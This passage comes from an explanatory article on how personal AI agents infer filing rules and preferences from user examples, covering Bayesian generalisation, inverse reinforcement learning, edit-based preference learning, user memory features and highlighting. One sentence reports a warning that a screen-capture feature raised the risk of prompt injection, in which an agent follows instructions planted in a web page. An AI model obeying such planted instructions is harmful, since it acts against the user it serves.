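| Three receipts from the same company | 0.96 | 0.04 | Under 0.001 |
| Two receipts from different taxi companies | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The third row favours the narrowest set, receipts from this company, because three matching examples would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. If she were picking at random from all her taxi receipts, the chance that all three would come from this company would be (10/40)³, or 1 in 64. If she were picking from all her receipts, it would be 1 in 8,000. A single receipt from a second company would overturn that conclusion by ruling out the narrowest set.

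To decide about a new receipt, the agent can add up the probabilities of all the rules that cover it instead of choosing one rule. After one example, the chance that another taxi company's receipt belongs in "Travel" is 0.37 + 0.04, or 0.41. After three examples from the same company, it falls to 0.04. So extra examples can make a learner generalise more narrowly even when none of them contradicts the broader rules.

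In experiments with invented words, people similarly applied a new word more broadly after one example than after three. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the principle across a varied collection of datasets, but they considered it far from settled whether it is a general law of thought.

A later comparison suggests that, at least in the number game, considering several possible rules at once matters more to how people generalise than the size principle does. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used data from this game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong to the same hidden set. They measured how far a Bayesian model's predictions were from people's answers, with 0 as a perfect match. The baseline model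 scored 0.36. Removing the size principle improved the score slightly, to 0.33, while restricting the model to its single most probable rule worsened it to 0.60.

### When the examples just arrived

The size principle holds only if the examples are drawn from the set the user has in mind. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) calls this *strong sampling* and credits the term to earlier work by Joshua Tenenbaum and Griffiths. Under *weak sampling*, something else picks the cases and the user only marks whether each one belongs to the set.

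An agent that watches someone deal with her mail is usually in the second position. The receipt arrived because she took a taxi, whatever her filing habits, so its arrival is equally probable under all three rules. The sizes of the sets therefore don't help the agent choose between the rules, and the posterior stays at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after one, three or thirty receipts from that company. Three in a row may only show that she always uses the same firm.

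A receipt from a second taxi company still rules out the narrowest set, but the probabilities of the other two are now 0.625 and 0.375, so "all receipts" remains a serious possibility. The agent can rule it out only by noticing which receipts she leaves out of the folder. That evidence is ambiguous, because a lunch receipt still in the inbox on Friday may mean that lunches don't belong in "Travel" or that she hasn't filed it yet.

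The same examples can lead an agent to act or not, depending on its sampling assumption. After a user drags three receipts from one company into "Travel", the chance that another company's receipt belongs there is 0.04 under strong sampling and 0.80 under weak sampling. With a "do-it" threshold of 0.75, like the one the mail clerk's user could set, the agent would file that receipt without asking under weak sampling and leave it alone under strong sampling.

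### Teaching and merely doing

An agent can learn more from examples a user chose in order to teach it than from examples produced by either kind of sampling. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching "even numbers" with three numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely to come up at random, but no sensible teacher would choose the first, because the learner would think the lesson was "the number 2".

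Shafto and colleagues turned this intuition into a pair of equations. The teacher picks examples according to how strongly they would lead the learner to the right rule:

P(examples | rule) ∝ P(rule | examples)^α

When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit, and when α is very large, she always picks the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. The learner applies Bayes' rule with this formula in place of (1/size)ⁿ. The teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other, so Shafto and colleagues solve the equations by updating each in turn until the answers stop changing.

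One round is enough to show the effect on the receipts. Suppose the user means all taxis and teaches with two receipts. Under the size principle, her rule would have a probability of 0.98 if the receipts came from different companies, but only 0.13 if both came from the original company. She is therefore about seven times as likely to choose any particular mixed pair as any particular pair from that company. If an agent takes this into account and still sees two receipts from the original company, its probability that she means only that company rises from 0.86 under the size principle to about 0.98.

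Shafto and colleagues tested the idea with 73 students in a game about rectangles. Those in the teacher's role saw a rectangle on a board and marked points to help someone else work out where it was. When they marked two points, the corners got 87% of the marks inside the rectangle, after adjusting for area. Marks outside it were nearly always close to the boundary. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with those points at the corners, while learners who had chosen which points to ask about did not. The two groups of learners saw different sets of points, so the comparison is imperfect, but the pattern fits the theory well.

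Ho and colleagues found the same difference in demonstrations. Their participants moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where stepping on some colours lost them points. Participants who were just playing took efficient routes to the goal, while those who knew that a partner would learn from watching them made detours across several safe colours. The second group also returned to tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the first. An algorithm for inferring the value of each colour learned more accurately from the demonstrations intended to teach, although it was not designed for deliberate teaching.

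An agent that copies steps could misread such a demonstration by treating the detours as part of the job. Cleaning up the recording could also remove useful information. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, observe that a person showing a child how to tie her shoes slows down, exaggerates, pauses and repeats the key movements, which helps the child tell the essential steps from the incidental ones. If the user repeated a step for emphasis, a system such as Work2Skill, which leaves out most retries, might mistake the repetition for a retry and remove it.

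Someone who presses Record to make a skill means to teach, but she may not have chosen a good example. She may well record whichever expense claim she has to file that day, and an agent that treats its details as deliberate hints will read too much into them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note that an observer may have to infer both whether a demonstration is meant to communicate anything and what it communicates.

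Even a careful teacher may misjudge what the agent notices. *Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game to compare demonstration with language when teacher and learner did not perceive the same things. It reports that the mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. Exactly how far a filing rule extends is one such nuance, which is a reason to let users add words or marks to their demonstrations.

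### Where the sizes and priors come from

The worked example assumes sizes that a real agent would have to estimate. It could count the receipts already in the user's mail, but the count depends on where it looks. Suppose she has 15 taxi receipts, 10 of them from one company. After three receipts from that company, the probability of the hypothesis "that company" is 0.57, compared with 0.96 under the original sizes. If she has just moved to a city with different taxi firms, last year's mail is a poor guide.

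Priors matter most when examples are few. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.05 for "that company" and 0.65 for "all taxis", because this user almost never files by company. One receipt raises "that company" to only 0.22, well below "all taxis", but after three receipts it leads at 0.83. The size factor now outweighs the prior. This is helpful if she picked the three receipts from the set she meant, but harmful if they were just the ones that happened to arrive.

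The formula also assumes the examples were picked independently, but people often don't teach that way. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) describes people teaching text patterns by giving strings that match and strings that don't. Their helpful examples came in clusters, each example related to the ones before. A learner designed to expect clusters can benefit greatly from them. A learner that multiplies by 1/size for every example will count near-copies as separate evidence, such as three taxi receipts dragged over together from the same business trip.

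A missing rule is a worse problem than a wrong probability. Suppose she files only rides to see clients, and happens to have used one company for all of them. "Rides to clients" isn't among the three rules, so the agent can't give it any probability. After three receipts it assigns 0.96 to "that company" and files her Saturday ride to the cinema. The 0.96 is relative only to the other listed rules, so it would be just as high if every rule on the list were wrong. A Bayesian learner has the same limitation here as TGenvs had with dates.

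### What a language model assumes

Current personal agents rely on a language model to judge how widely a lesson applies. The model has no list of sets, sizes and priors that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to infer its assumptions from its behaviour.

An early study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models showed clear biases towards certain features. For instance, they were much more likely to label a text by its sentiment than by its punctuation. An added instruction could shift the choice, but strong biases were hard to override. Most users would also choose sentiment over punctuation, so an agent with this bias needs fewer examples from them. The few who sort by something superficial would have trouble teaching the agent to do the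 same.

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the number game to OpenAI's o1-mini, an older model. After seeing a single number, it accepted almost nothing else, whereas people accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property, such as being a multiple of five. With more examples it found mathematical rules but showed little of the human tendency to accept nearby numbers. The Bayesian variant that best matched its answers has no priors and picks the rule that makes the examples most probable. With one example, that rule is the smallest set containing it, so an agent that handled the taxi receipt this way would badly under-generalise.

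Newer models can err in the other direction. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments. One item from the number game gave 15, 39 and 35 as examples and asked whether 41 was likely to come next. Two of 11 people (18%) thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues chose the item for the extreme gap between people and models and call such cases illustrative, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

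"Odd numbers" is also a reasonable answer. It covers 50 of the numbers up to 100, while the range from 15 to 39 covers 25, so with three examples the size principle favours the range by 2³, or 8 to 1. But odd numbers are a much more familiar set than that exact range, and a strong enough prior would reverse the result. The unanimity should worry the designer of a personal agent, because an agent that is always certain of its rule has no reason to check with the user.

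Wu and colleagues also found this on a larger scale, and describe the judgments of leading models as over-confident and too uniform. When they asked a model the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers varied about 72% as much as people's did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. An agent therefore can't learn much about its own uncertainty by running the model ten times and counting votes. Asking the model to estimate the spread of people's answers worked better. In 91% of the text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was closer to the real spread than its repeated answers were. However, these estimates are about people in general, and an agent needs to know about one person.

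Another approach is to write the assumptions down instead of leaving them inside the model. The system in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) expresses its candidate rules for the number game in English and translates each into a short program that lists the numbers it covers. It then weighs the rules with an explicit prior tuned to people's average judgments. An agent could do the same with "receipts from this company" and "receipts from any taxi", and count how many past messages each one covers. The system has to use the examples to propose rules, because there are too many possible rules to guess blindly. If the language model never proposes "rides to clients", the agent can't choose that rule, however carefully it weighs the others.

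## How does an agent infer what a user prefers from what the user does?

Preferences come in degrees, unlike a filing rule, which either covers a receipt or doesn't. A user often trades one preference against another, as when she pays £40 more to avoid changing planes. An agent booking her next flight needs to estimate how much each feature of a flight matters to her, and often its only evidence is what she booked before.

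*Inverse reinforcement learning* makes this estimate by working backwards from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a score for how good each outcome is, and the software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. In the inverse problem, the software starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible. In the grid experiment by Ho and colleagues, the algorithm solved a problem of this kind when it inferred the value of each tile colour from people's routes.

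### The choice model

Picking a flight is a simple case because a single action settles the outcome. A standard model gives the probability that the user picks option i:

P(option i) = exp(β θ·φ_i) / Σ_j exp(β θ·φ_j)

Here φ_i is the list of option i's feature values, such as 1 for a direct flight and 0 for an indirect one, and θ is a matching list of weights, which the agent has to estimate. The product θ·φ_i is the option's score, found by multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding up the results. The function exp turns each score into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over every option j the user could have picked makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how consistently she picks the option with the highest score. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the highest-scoring option.

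Suppose a user picks a direct morning flight over an indirect afternoon one on three occasions. If β is 1 and the weights are 1 on "direct" and 0 on "morning", her flight scores 1 and the other scores 0. The probability of each choice is then e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the probability of all three is 0.73³, or 0.39. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as 0 on "direct" and 1 on "morning", gives the same probabilities.

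| Weight on "direct" | Weight on "morning" | Probability of her three choices | Chance that she takes a direct afternoon flight over an indirect morning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

The user in the last row dislikes morning flights but takes them to avoid connections. An agent that settled on the second row would book her an early flight with a connection, the option she wants least.

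Thirty more choices between the same two kinds of flight would leave the rows tied. A choice between a direct afternoon flight and an indirect morning one would start to separate them. If she took the direct flight, the odds of the first row against the second would be multiplied by about 2.7, and three such choices would multiply them by 20. The agent can wait for a choice like that, offer her one, or ask her to mark what mattered in a booking she has already made.

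### Behaviour underdetermines preferences

The tie between the flights is an example of how behaviour generally *underdetermines* preferences, meaning that many sets of preferences predict the same choices equally well.

β and θ appear in the formula only as a product, so a careful user with mild preferences (β = 2, weight 0.5) makes the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences (β = 0.5, weight 2). The agent can't tell from her bookings whether the user strongly dislikes connecting flights or barely minds them. Features that all the options share cancel out. If every flight on the page was economy, the weight on "economy" multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the agent learns nothing about whether she would fly business class.

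Three identical choices can also make an agent far too confident about what the user prefers. A weight of 3 on "direct" gives those choices a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.39 for a weight of 1, and larger weights fit even better. Unless the agent starts with a prior that makes huge weights improbable, its best estimate of the weight is infinite.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes she compared the options and picked on their merits. With β = −1 and a weight of −1 on "direct", it describes someone who hates direct flights and tends to choose what she hates, and the three bookings again have a probability of 0.39. We can reject that explanation by common sense, but not from the bookings alone. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that her employer's travel site lists direct flights first, or that her meetings all started at noon. An agent that mistakes her employer's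 policy for her own taste will apply it to her holidays too.

### Copying the wrong cue

An agent can also copy the user's actions without inferring preferences. In *imitation learning*, software learns a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions, from recorded examples. The mail clerk was an early case. Copying avoids estimating weights, but the policy may still depend on "morning" when the user was choosing based on "direct".

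In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan and colleagues (2019) named this problem "causal misidentification" and described it as fundamental to imitation learning. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) define causal confusion as a policy's reliance on features that correlate with the expert's actions but don't cause them. Such a policy makes few errors on recorded data but performs poorly when its own actions are carried out.

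A user might clear her inbox in runs, archiving ten newsletters and then answering five clients. A policy that repeats her last action gets 13 of the 14 actions after the first right without reading a message. When it runs on its own, it repeats its own last action instead, so after archiving one newsletter it archives everything, including the clients' messages. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and considers it widespread. Testing the policy on more recordings of the user wouldn't expose the problem, because she works in runs in those too. Giving an agent more information can make it worse, since it can take this shortcut only if it can see the previous action.

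In De Haan and colleagues' remedy, the software splits what it observes into separate factors, trains a policy that can treat any subset of them as the causes, and then tries the policy out to find which subset works. The number of subsets doubles with each added factor, so 20 factors give more than a million. De Haan and colleagues validated the method only in simplified, synthetic settings. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the starting state and use the results to hide misleading factors from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a factor that influenced the expert. They applied it to two standard control problems, CartPole and Reacher.

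Both remedies rely on experiments, which do little harm in a simulator. But a personal agent that books an indirect flight to learn whether the user minds spends her money and may lengthen her trip by hours, so asking her is usually a better way to find out.

### Learning from edits

Language models let researchers write down an inferred preference as a sentence. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) does this using users' edits, which writing assistants collect anyway. The assistant drafts an email or a summary, and the user corrects it before using it. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) she inserts, deletes or replaces shows how much work the draft left her. In the paper's framework, PRELUDE, the agent infers a description of her preference before each draft and aims to keep the total amount of editing low.

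Their algorithm for this, CIPHER, repeats four steps:

1. It finds the past documents most similar to the new one (five, in one version).
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those documents into a single description.
3. The agent writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the same description with the new document. If she changes more, it asks the model what preference would explain her edits and stores the answer.

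Like the mail clerk, this method consults the nearest past cases, but it produces a phrase such as "bullet points" instead of a folder. The fourth step treats light editing as approval, so a user who accepts a poor draft in a hurry will reinforce a wrong preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 simulating the user, in 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails. The simulated user's preferences depended on the document's source, which the agent never saw. For example, news had to be retold playfully for young children, and Wikipedia pages had to be summarised in brief bullet points. Emails to friends had to be informal with no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting. The table shows the total editing, in tokens, averaged over three runs.

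| How the agent learned | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits as examples in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

This version of CIPHER cut editing by about a third on summaries and two-thirds on emails. A version with a different similarity measure cut editing by 73% on emails. On summaries, CIPHER achieved only 37% of the improvement that knowing the true preference would have brought (last row).

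The second row is the most relevant to over-generalisation. An agent that learned one preference and used it everywhere caused 20% more editing on summaries than an agent that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a stated preference pushes the model further towards one style, so a wrong preference leads to more editing than having none. The single preference helped a little on emails, perhaps because the styles had more in common.

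CIPHER seems to have over-generalised too. Gao and colleagues print a sample of the preferences it learned for each kind of document. For research abstracts, the simulated user's preference was a tweet-like style with emojis. CIPHER's descriptions at rounds 20, 111 and 193 all include the emojis, but they also include bullet points, which were part of the user's preference only for Wikipedia pages. The bullet points may have come from Wikipedia summaries that CIPHER judged similar and merged in, and the user's edits had not removed them from the descriptions by the end.

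People played a small part in the evaluation. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and voted for CIPHER's over those from the agent with past edits in its prompt 73% of the time. Other participants edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the agent that knew the preference. Neither test involved people's own tastes, which may be vaguer than "bullet points" and may change over time.

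Written preferences are attractive partly because the user can read and correct them, but a fluent sentence can hide ambiguity in the evidence. "Prefers direct morning flights" fits all three bookings but leaves out the possibility that either the direct route or the morning departure may have been a coincidence. "Has booked three direct flights, all in the morning" would be a safer note.

### Tuning a model on a few demonstrations

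In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) introduced DITTO, a method that changes the model itself using fewer than ten demonstrations, such as emails the user has written. DITTO assumes that the user would prefer each demonstration to anything the model writes for the same task. It therefore ranks each demonstration above the model's drafts, including drafts from earlier stages of training. Training on these comparisons moves the model towards the user's way of writing.

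In a user study, people supplied demonstrations for tasks such as asking an advisor for feedback, then judged the output of several methods. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations won 55.5%, and putting the demonstrations in the prompt won 51.6%. Prompts that participants wrote and repeatedly revised themselves won 46.9%, and the model with no personal information won 27.3%. Describing what they wanted helped people a good deal, but demonstrating it through DITTO helped more, much as Lieberman and Maulsby had argued about editing tasks.

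Gao and colleagues objected to tuning a model for each user because doing so for millions of people is expensive, and because the safety tests a company runs before release may no longer hold once the model has changed. A tuned model is also harder to correct, because the user can't delete a preference that exists only in its weights the way they could delete the line "prefers bullet points" from a text file.

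Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurately a 2026 model would infer a preference. The designs are less dated. Like CIPHER, OpenAI's 2026 products store what they learn about a user as text, but they draw on much more than edits.

### User models built from screen activity

Edits and sample emails cover only the tasks a user brings to the agent. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system meant to learn from anything a person does on a computer. A model turns unstructured records, such as screenshots, into *propositions*, which are plain sentences about the user's behaviour, knowledge, beliefs and preferences. For instance, it can infer from a message thread with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. The system gives each proposition a confidence level, which it revises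 as it observes more. GUMBO, an assistant built on this system, looks for useful things to do and does some of them without being asked.

Shaikh and colleagues report that the inferences were accurate and well calibrated, meaning that the confidence levels matched how often the propositions were true. Calibration helps in a case like the flights, where the system could hold "prefers direct flights" and "prefers morning flights" at middling confidence and raise the first when she books a direct afternoon flight. However, a confidence level doesn't show how widely a preference applies. Her work trips may justify 95% confidence in "prefers direct flights", but an agent can't tell from that number what to do when she is paying for a family of five.

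### How user memory works

*User memory* is a store of notes about a user. When a new task begins, the software adds some of these notes to the model's prompt, without changing the model itself. The model takes them into account as it would any other part of the prompt.

According to *Memories*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, once a conversation has been idle for long enough, a model extracts notes on anything likely to be useful later, such as a stable preference or a recurring workflow. Another pass consolidates the notes from many conversations. The resulting files, stored on the user's computer, hold summaries, longer-lasting entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence from the original conversations. Codex adds these memories to future sessions unless the user turns this off, either entirely or for a single conversation.

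Consolidating observations into a summary is convenient but can omit when a preference applies. If three work trips become "prefers direct flights", an agent that reads only the summary has no record that the evidence came from work trips. Keeping the supporting evidence helps if the agent looks at it. OpenAI advises users to put rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file and to treat memories as an aid to recall.

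ChatGPT has a similar system for general use. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories, a list of individual items, from a newer version that continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and region, it may also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches this material only when relevant context is likely to improve the response, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a restaurant search.

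The software therefore sets the scope of a stored preference when it retrieves the note, often long after storing it. Retrieving "vegetarian" is probably right when the user is searching for her own dinner, but it may be wrong when she is booking for a client. OpenAI's help page does not explain how ChatGPT judges relevance. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, an Embrace The Red blog post on an earlier version, also noted that the details of how the chat-history feature worked were unknown. ChatGPT may list the memories, chats or files behind an answer and let the user mark one as not relevant, but the list may be incomplete.

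Memory can also create a feedback loop. Suppose an agent reads "prefers morning flights" in its memory and books three more of them, which the user accepts because she is busy. Her history now contains six morning flights, and an agent that treats them all as her choices will become more confident that she prefers them. De Haan and colleagues warned in 2019 that such feedback can lead to causal misidentification in deployed systems generally. An agent can guard against this by recording who made each choice and giving less weight to its own.

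### Chronicle and Computer History

OpenAI introduced Chronicle on 20 April 2026, according to the announcement quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*. It was an optional research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on the Mac, meant to save users from explaining to Codex what they had been working on. A user could refer to an error message she had just seen, and Codex would identify it.

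OpenAI's Chronicle feature was similar in design to the general user model. According to its documentation page, *Chronicle*, it captured the screen and periodically started a temporary Codex session to summarise recent activity. The session could read selected screenshots, text extracted from them, timings and file paths. The session ran on OpenAI's servers, and the summaries were saved on the user's computer as unencrypted text files, which she could read, edit or delete. While Chronicle was running, it deleted screenshots more than six hours old. OpenAI warned that Chronicle increased the risk of *prompt injection*, in which a web page contains instructions aimed at the agent and the agent follows them.

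Chronicle lasted less than four months. On 13 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced Computer History, which 9to5Mac reports is a rebuilt replacement. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Computer History uses the Mac's accessibility framework to record clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. The feature takes no screenshots.

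This change makes preferences harder to infer. The denominator of the choice formula sums over every option the user could have picked, so an agent needs to know what she turned down. A screenshot of a booking page shows the flights she rejected. A log of clicks and keystrokes may show only the one she chose, although the software can also read some on-screen text.

MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, written within a day of the launch, shows what the notes look like. ChatGPT wrote one every ten minutes. The sample is almost 700 words long and describes the reviewer drafting his article, checking documentation, exchanging messages with a colleague and queuing a screenshot for upload. It is careful in places, recording that nobody observed the upload finish. A section labelled as important context about the user lists files, apps and the colleague's name. The extracts MacStories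 quotes record what the reviewer did but contain hardly anything about what he likes, so a model that reads them later still has to infer his preferences from his actions.

The reviewer was most interested in using the diary to make skills, with a request such as "I just did X. Turn it into a skill." He had not yet tested how well this works. It would spare users from pressing Record, but the timing of the request could matter because Computer History deletes the raw events after 48 hours. A skill requested the following week would have to come from the ten-minute summaries, which contain only the details a model selected.

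## What does highlighting tell an agent that a label or a demonstration does not?

The agent in the flight example had seen its user pick a direct morning flight three times. A weight of 1 on "direct" and 0 on "morning" explained those bookings as well as the reverse. A *label*, meaning a verdict on a whole example such as a thumbs up, would not show which weighting was right, because the flight she approved of was both direct and in the morning. But if she marks the word "direct" on the booking and leaves the departure time unmarked, the agent has some evidence of which feature she cared about.

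To get a sense of how much that evidence is worth, suppose that people are more likely to mark features that matter more to them, just as they are more likely to choose options with higher scores:

P(she marks feature f) = exp(w_f) / Σ_g exp(w_g)

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, and the sum runs over every feature g she could have marked, in this case "direct" and "morning". If only "direct" matters to her, she marks it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If only "morning" matters, she marks "direct" with probability 0.27. The two explanations were equally likely before the mark, so their probabilities are now 0.73 and 0.27. A second mark on "direct", on another booking, would raise the probability that only "direct" matters to 0.88.

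In this model, the mark multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Seeing her choose a direct afternoon flight over an indirect morning one would have exactly the same effect. The agent might wait months to see such a choice, but she can mark a booking she has already made.

The model is only an illustration, and it leaves much unresolved even if people behave as it assumes. The next table applies it to all four pairs of weights from the flight example, with each pair equally probable at the start.

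| Weight on "direct" | Weight on "morning" | Chance that she marks "direct" | Probability before the mark | Probability after the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The leading explanation is now that she dislikes morning flights, although she has given no sign of it. The agent has fairly strong evidence that "direct" matters, but little evidence of how much it matters or what she thinks of mornings.

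### Pointing during a demonstration

Cima, the program that grew out of the Turvy study, had a menu command called "Look at this". In *Learning to Describe Data in Actions*, Maulsby and Witten explain it with the example of a user who wants to pick the local phone numbers, which have the area code 617, out of an address list.

Without hints, she selects 243–6166 and then 220–7299, and Cima looks for any three digits followed by four more. It gets the next number right but then picks 255–6191, which has a different area code, and she has to reject it. Cima can't find a general pattern in the numbers themselves that separates the local ones, so it turns to the surrounding text and finds "617)". With a hint, she also selects "(617)" in the first example and chooses "Look at this", so Cima examines the preceding text right away. After the second example, its rule finds every local number except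 one listed without an area code.

The area code was on the screen in both versions of the lesson, but highlighting it directed Cima to it and prevented a mistake. A spoken hint helped less in the same task. When the user says "it follows my area code", Cima has no definition of "area code". It uses the closing bracket instead, which comes before phone numbers from every area, so it needs a counterexample to narrow the rule.

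Cima records each hint as a degree of belief that a feature is relevant, from −1 when the user states that it is irrelevant to 1 when she states that it is relevant. Pointing scores about 0.75, because Cima has to infer which feature she means. If she is sorting mail from Pattie Maes and points at "pattie" in the sender's address, she could mean "the sender's name begins with 'pattie'" or "the sender's name begins with a lower-case word". If both score the same for relevance, Cima applies other tests, starting with how well each feature separates the right examples from the wrong ones. The first feature covers mail from a single person and the second could cover mail from almost anyone, so choosing between them is the same problem of scope that the agent had with the taxi receipt.

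Maulsby and Witten could not yet run a live user study, so they replayed to Cima the instructions that people had given to Turvy, an agent operated by a researcher. Its predictions were 95% as accurate as Turvy's, but the hints did not significantly improve Cima's learning on average. Maulsby and Witten blame hints that people gave without referring to a particular example. Cima over-generalised some of these, applying them to unrelated examples, and so built overly specialised rules. The researcher had apparently taken the same hints more narrowly without realising it. Maulsby and Witten then changed Cima so that it still preferred features from such hints but no longer had to use them.

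Gamut, a system for building video games by demonstration, used highlighting to narrow the rules it considered. In *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, McDaniel describes a user who shows a character following a path and highlights the path. Gamut then considers only rules that connect the character to that path. McDaniel prefers this to showing the user a list of possible rules. A list works well when a few short phrases can describe the choices, but people can't reliably pick the right one when the difference lies deep inside a complicated expression.

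People can only highlight what they can see, and a game has plenty of hidden state. In Gamut, the user draws it. If a spaceship's speed matters, she attaches an arrow that shows how far and in which direction the ship will move, then demonstrates the move and highlights the arrow. Highlighting has the same limitation with personal agents. A user who files only the receipts for rides to see clients can't highlight "client" on a taxi receipt that doesn't mention one, so she would have to add a note.

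### Marking words as well as messages

When a user moves a message into "Travel", the label covers the whole message. A program that sorts mail then has to work out how much the sender, the word "taxi", the driver's name and everything else each mattered. In tandem learning, a method from Raghavan, Madani and Jones, people labelled whole documents and also judged which features were useful for sorting them, and the learner used both. *Learning from Labeled Features for Document Filtering* (Zhang, Zhang and Xing, 2014) reports that the tandem learning experiments showed that people can give accurate information about features, and that labelling a feature takes a fifth as long as labelling a document.

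A feature label can also carry more information than a document label. Suppose a filing rule depends on exactly one of 1,000 possible words. A yes-or-no label on a document can at best rule out half of the remaining words, so the learner needs about ten well-chosen labels to find the right one. A user who knows which word matters can identify it by marking it once.

In *discriminative feature feedback*, the teacher names a feature that distinguishes one example from another. Dasgupta and colleagues introduced this formal setting in 2018, as *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) recounts. If an agent mistakenly puts a lunch receipt in "Travel" because it resembles the taxi receipt, the user moves it out and marks "taxi" as something the taxi receipt has but the lunch receipt lacks. This is more useful than a mark on the taxi receipt alone, since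 the agent also learns one kind of receipt that doesn't belong in "Travel".

Dasgupta and Sabato, in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), proved limits on how many mistakes a learner will make with such feedback, even if the person giving it is imperfect. The limits do not depend on the number of features, which is encouraging for an agent that reads email, where every word is a possible feature. But the theorem assumes an idealised teacher and learner, and it gives no error rate for a real inbox.

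### Correcting what the agent shows

A user who marks "taxi" may not know whether the agent was already using that word. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, had the software explain its reasons first. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program with folders. Beside each message, it shows the words that led to the predicted folder, with the more influential ones in larger type. The user can add words, remove them or change how much they count.

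Kulesza and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to "sports" if it mentions hockey and to "project" if it concerns their work. If she only moves messages between folders, the program may learn to sort them by sender. She also has too little mail from Bob to teach it the difference, and the hockey season may be over before she has enough.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the evidence from each word. It estimates how common a word is in a folder like this:

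P(word | folder) = (s + times the word appears in the folder) / (S + all words in the folder)

Here s is a small starting count for the word, usually 1, that keeps the result from being zero, and S is the sum of the starting counts for all the words the classifier knows. Suppose it knows 100 words, and the two folders contain equal numbers of messages and 200 words each. "Hockey" has appeared twice in "sports" and never in "project", so it favours "sports" by 3 to 1. "Bob" has appeared 4 times in "sports" and 19 times in "project", so it favours "project" by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. A new message containing each word once therefore goes to "project", by 4 to 3. Now suppose Alice increases the importance of "hockey", and the software responds by raising the word's starting count in "sports" from 1 to 10. "Hockey" then favours "sports" by almost 12 to 1, and the message goes to "sports" by nearly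 3 to 1.

Alice has fixed the mistake without finding another message from Bob. But her correction applies to anyone's mail that contains "hockey", including a note that a project meeting has moved because of a hockey match.

Kulesza and colleagues found that this approach increased people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. This is good evidence for letting users see and edit the features an agent relies on, but it comes from a simple classifier that the researchers chose partly because they could explain it accurately. They left open how well the approach would suit other models. A language model can readily list the words that supposedly led to its decision, but the list may not match what influenced the decision, in which case correcting the list might change nothing.

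### Marking what may vary

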